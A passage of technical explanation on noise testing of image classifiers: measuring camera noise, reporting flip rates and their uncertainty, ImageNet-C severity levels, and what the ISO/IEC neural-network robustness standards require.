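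A tester who knows where the classifier will be used can measure the noise there. For a camera, the tester can photograph a still scene twice and subtract one picture from the other. The difference contains the noise of both pictures, so its standard deviation is √2 times the σ of a single picture. If the difference has a standard deviation of 5 brightness steps out of 255, σ is about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise usually varies with the light and the camera settings, so the tester should repeat the measurement across the expected conditions. If the noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, for example after compression, adding recorded noise to the test pictures is more realistic than adding independent Gaussian noise.

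Without a measurement to justify a single σ, the tester can report the flip rate over a range of levels. The curve of flip rate against σ is smoother if the tester draws each noise vector once and multiplies it by every σ, because all levels then share the same random draws. The range should stop at the level where the noise makes the content of the pictures unrecognizable.

The number of pictures and the number of noisy copies of each have to appear next to the curve. Suppose 10% of pictures flip on every copy and the rest never do. A test with 100 pictures and 1,000 copies of each uses 100,000 draws, but only the pictures are independent. The standard error of the average flip rate is therefore 3 percentage points, rather than the 0.1 that 100,000 independent draws would give.

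The share of pictures with at least one flip is even harder to interpret without these numbers. If every picture has a flip rate of 0.1%, about 10% of pictures will show a flip in 100 copies, and about 63% will show one in 1,000 copies.

Hendrycks and Dietterich instead fixed five severities for each corruption in ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark described earlier. Laboratories that use the same levels can compare their results directly, which is difficult if each chooses its own range. But fixed levels may not match the noise of a particular camera, and an average over severities can hide where a classifier starts to fail. For example, accuracies of 80%, 75%, 70%, 15% and 10% average 50%, as do accuracies of 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%. A tester can address both problems and keep results comparable by including a benchmark's levels in a wider range and reporting every level separately.

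### What the standards require

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a joint series on the robustness of neural networks. An overview report in the series (ISO/IEC, 2021) describes a workflow in which the tester states the robustness goals and metrics, then plans the test, runs it and decides whether the network passes. The goals and thresholds are specific to each case. Under this workflow, the tester may change the metrics or add goals after a failed test, so a reader needs to know whether the noise level was set before or after the first results.

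The second part, ISO/IEC (2023), is a full standard and covers formal methods, which prove robustness mathematically. The third part, a draft from December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers statistical methods, including noise tests. Under the draft, developers should describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations their system has to withstand. They would also have to set and justify acceptance thresholds, and test each perturbation separately where possible, as well as in meaningful combinations. One example adds Gaussian and uniform noise to images but gives no strength for either. The draft was open for comment and could still change.

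Neither the 2021 workflow nor the draft's general requirements set a value of σ, so the tester has to choose one and justify it. For the camera above, the record could state that the test uses Gaussian noise at σ = 0.014, the highest level measured in use, and that the flip rate must be below 0.1%. If the tester made one noisy copy of each of 3,000 different pictures and found no flips, the test would show with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 0.1%.
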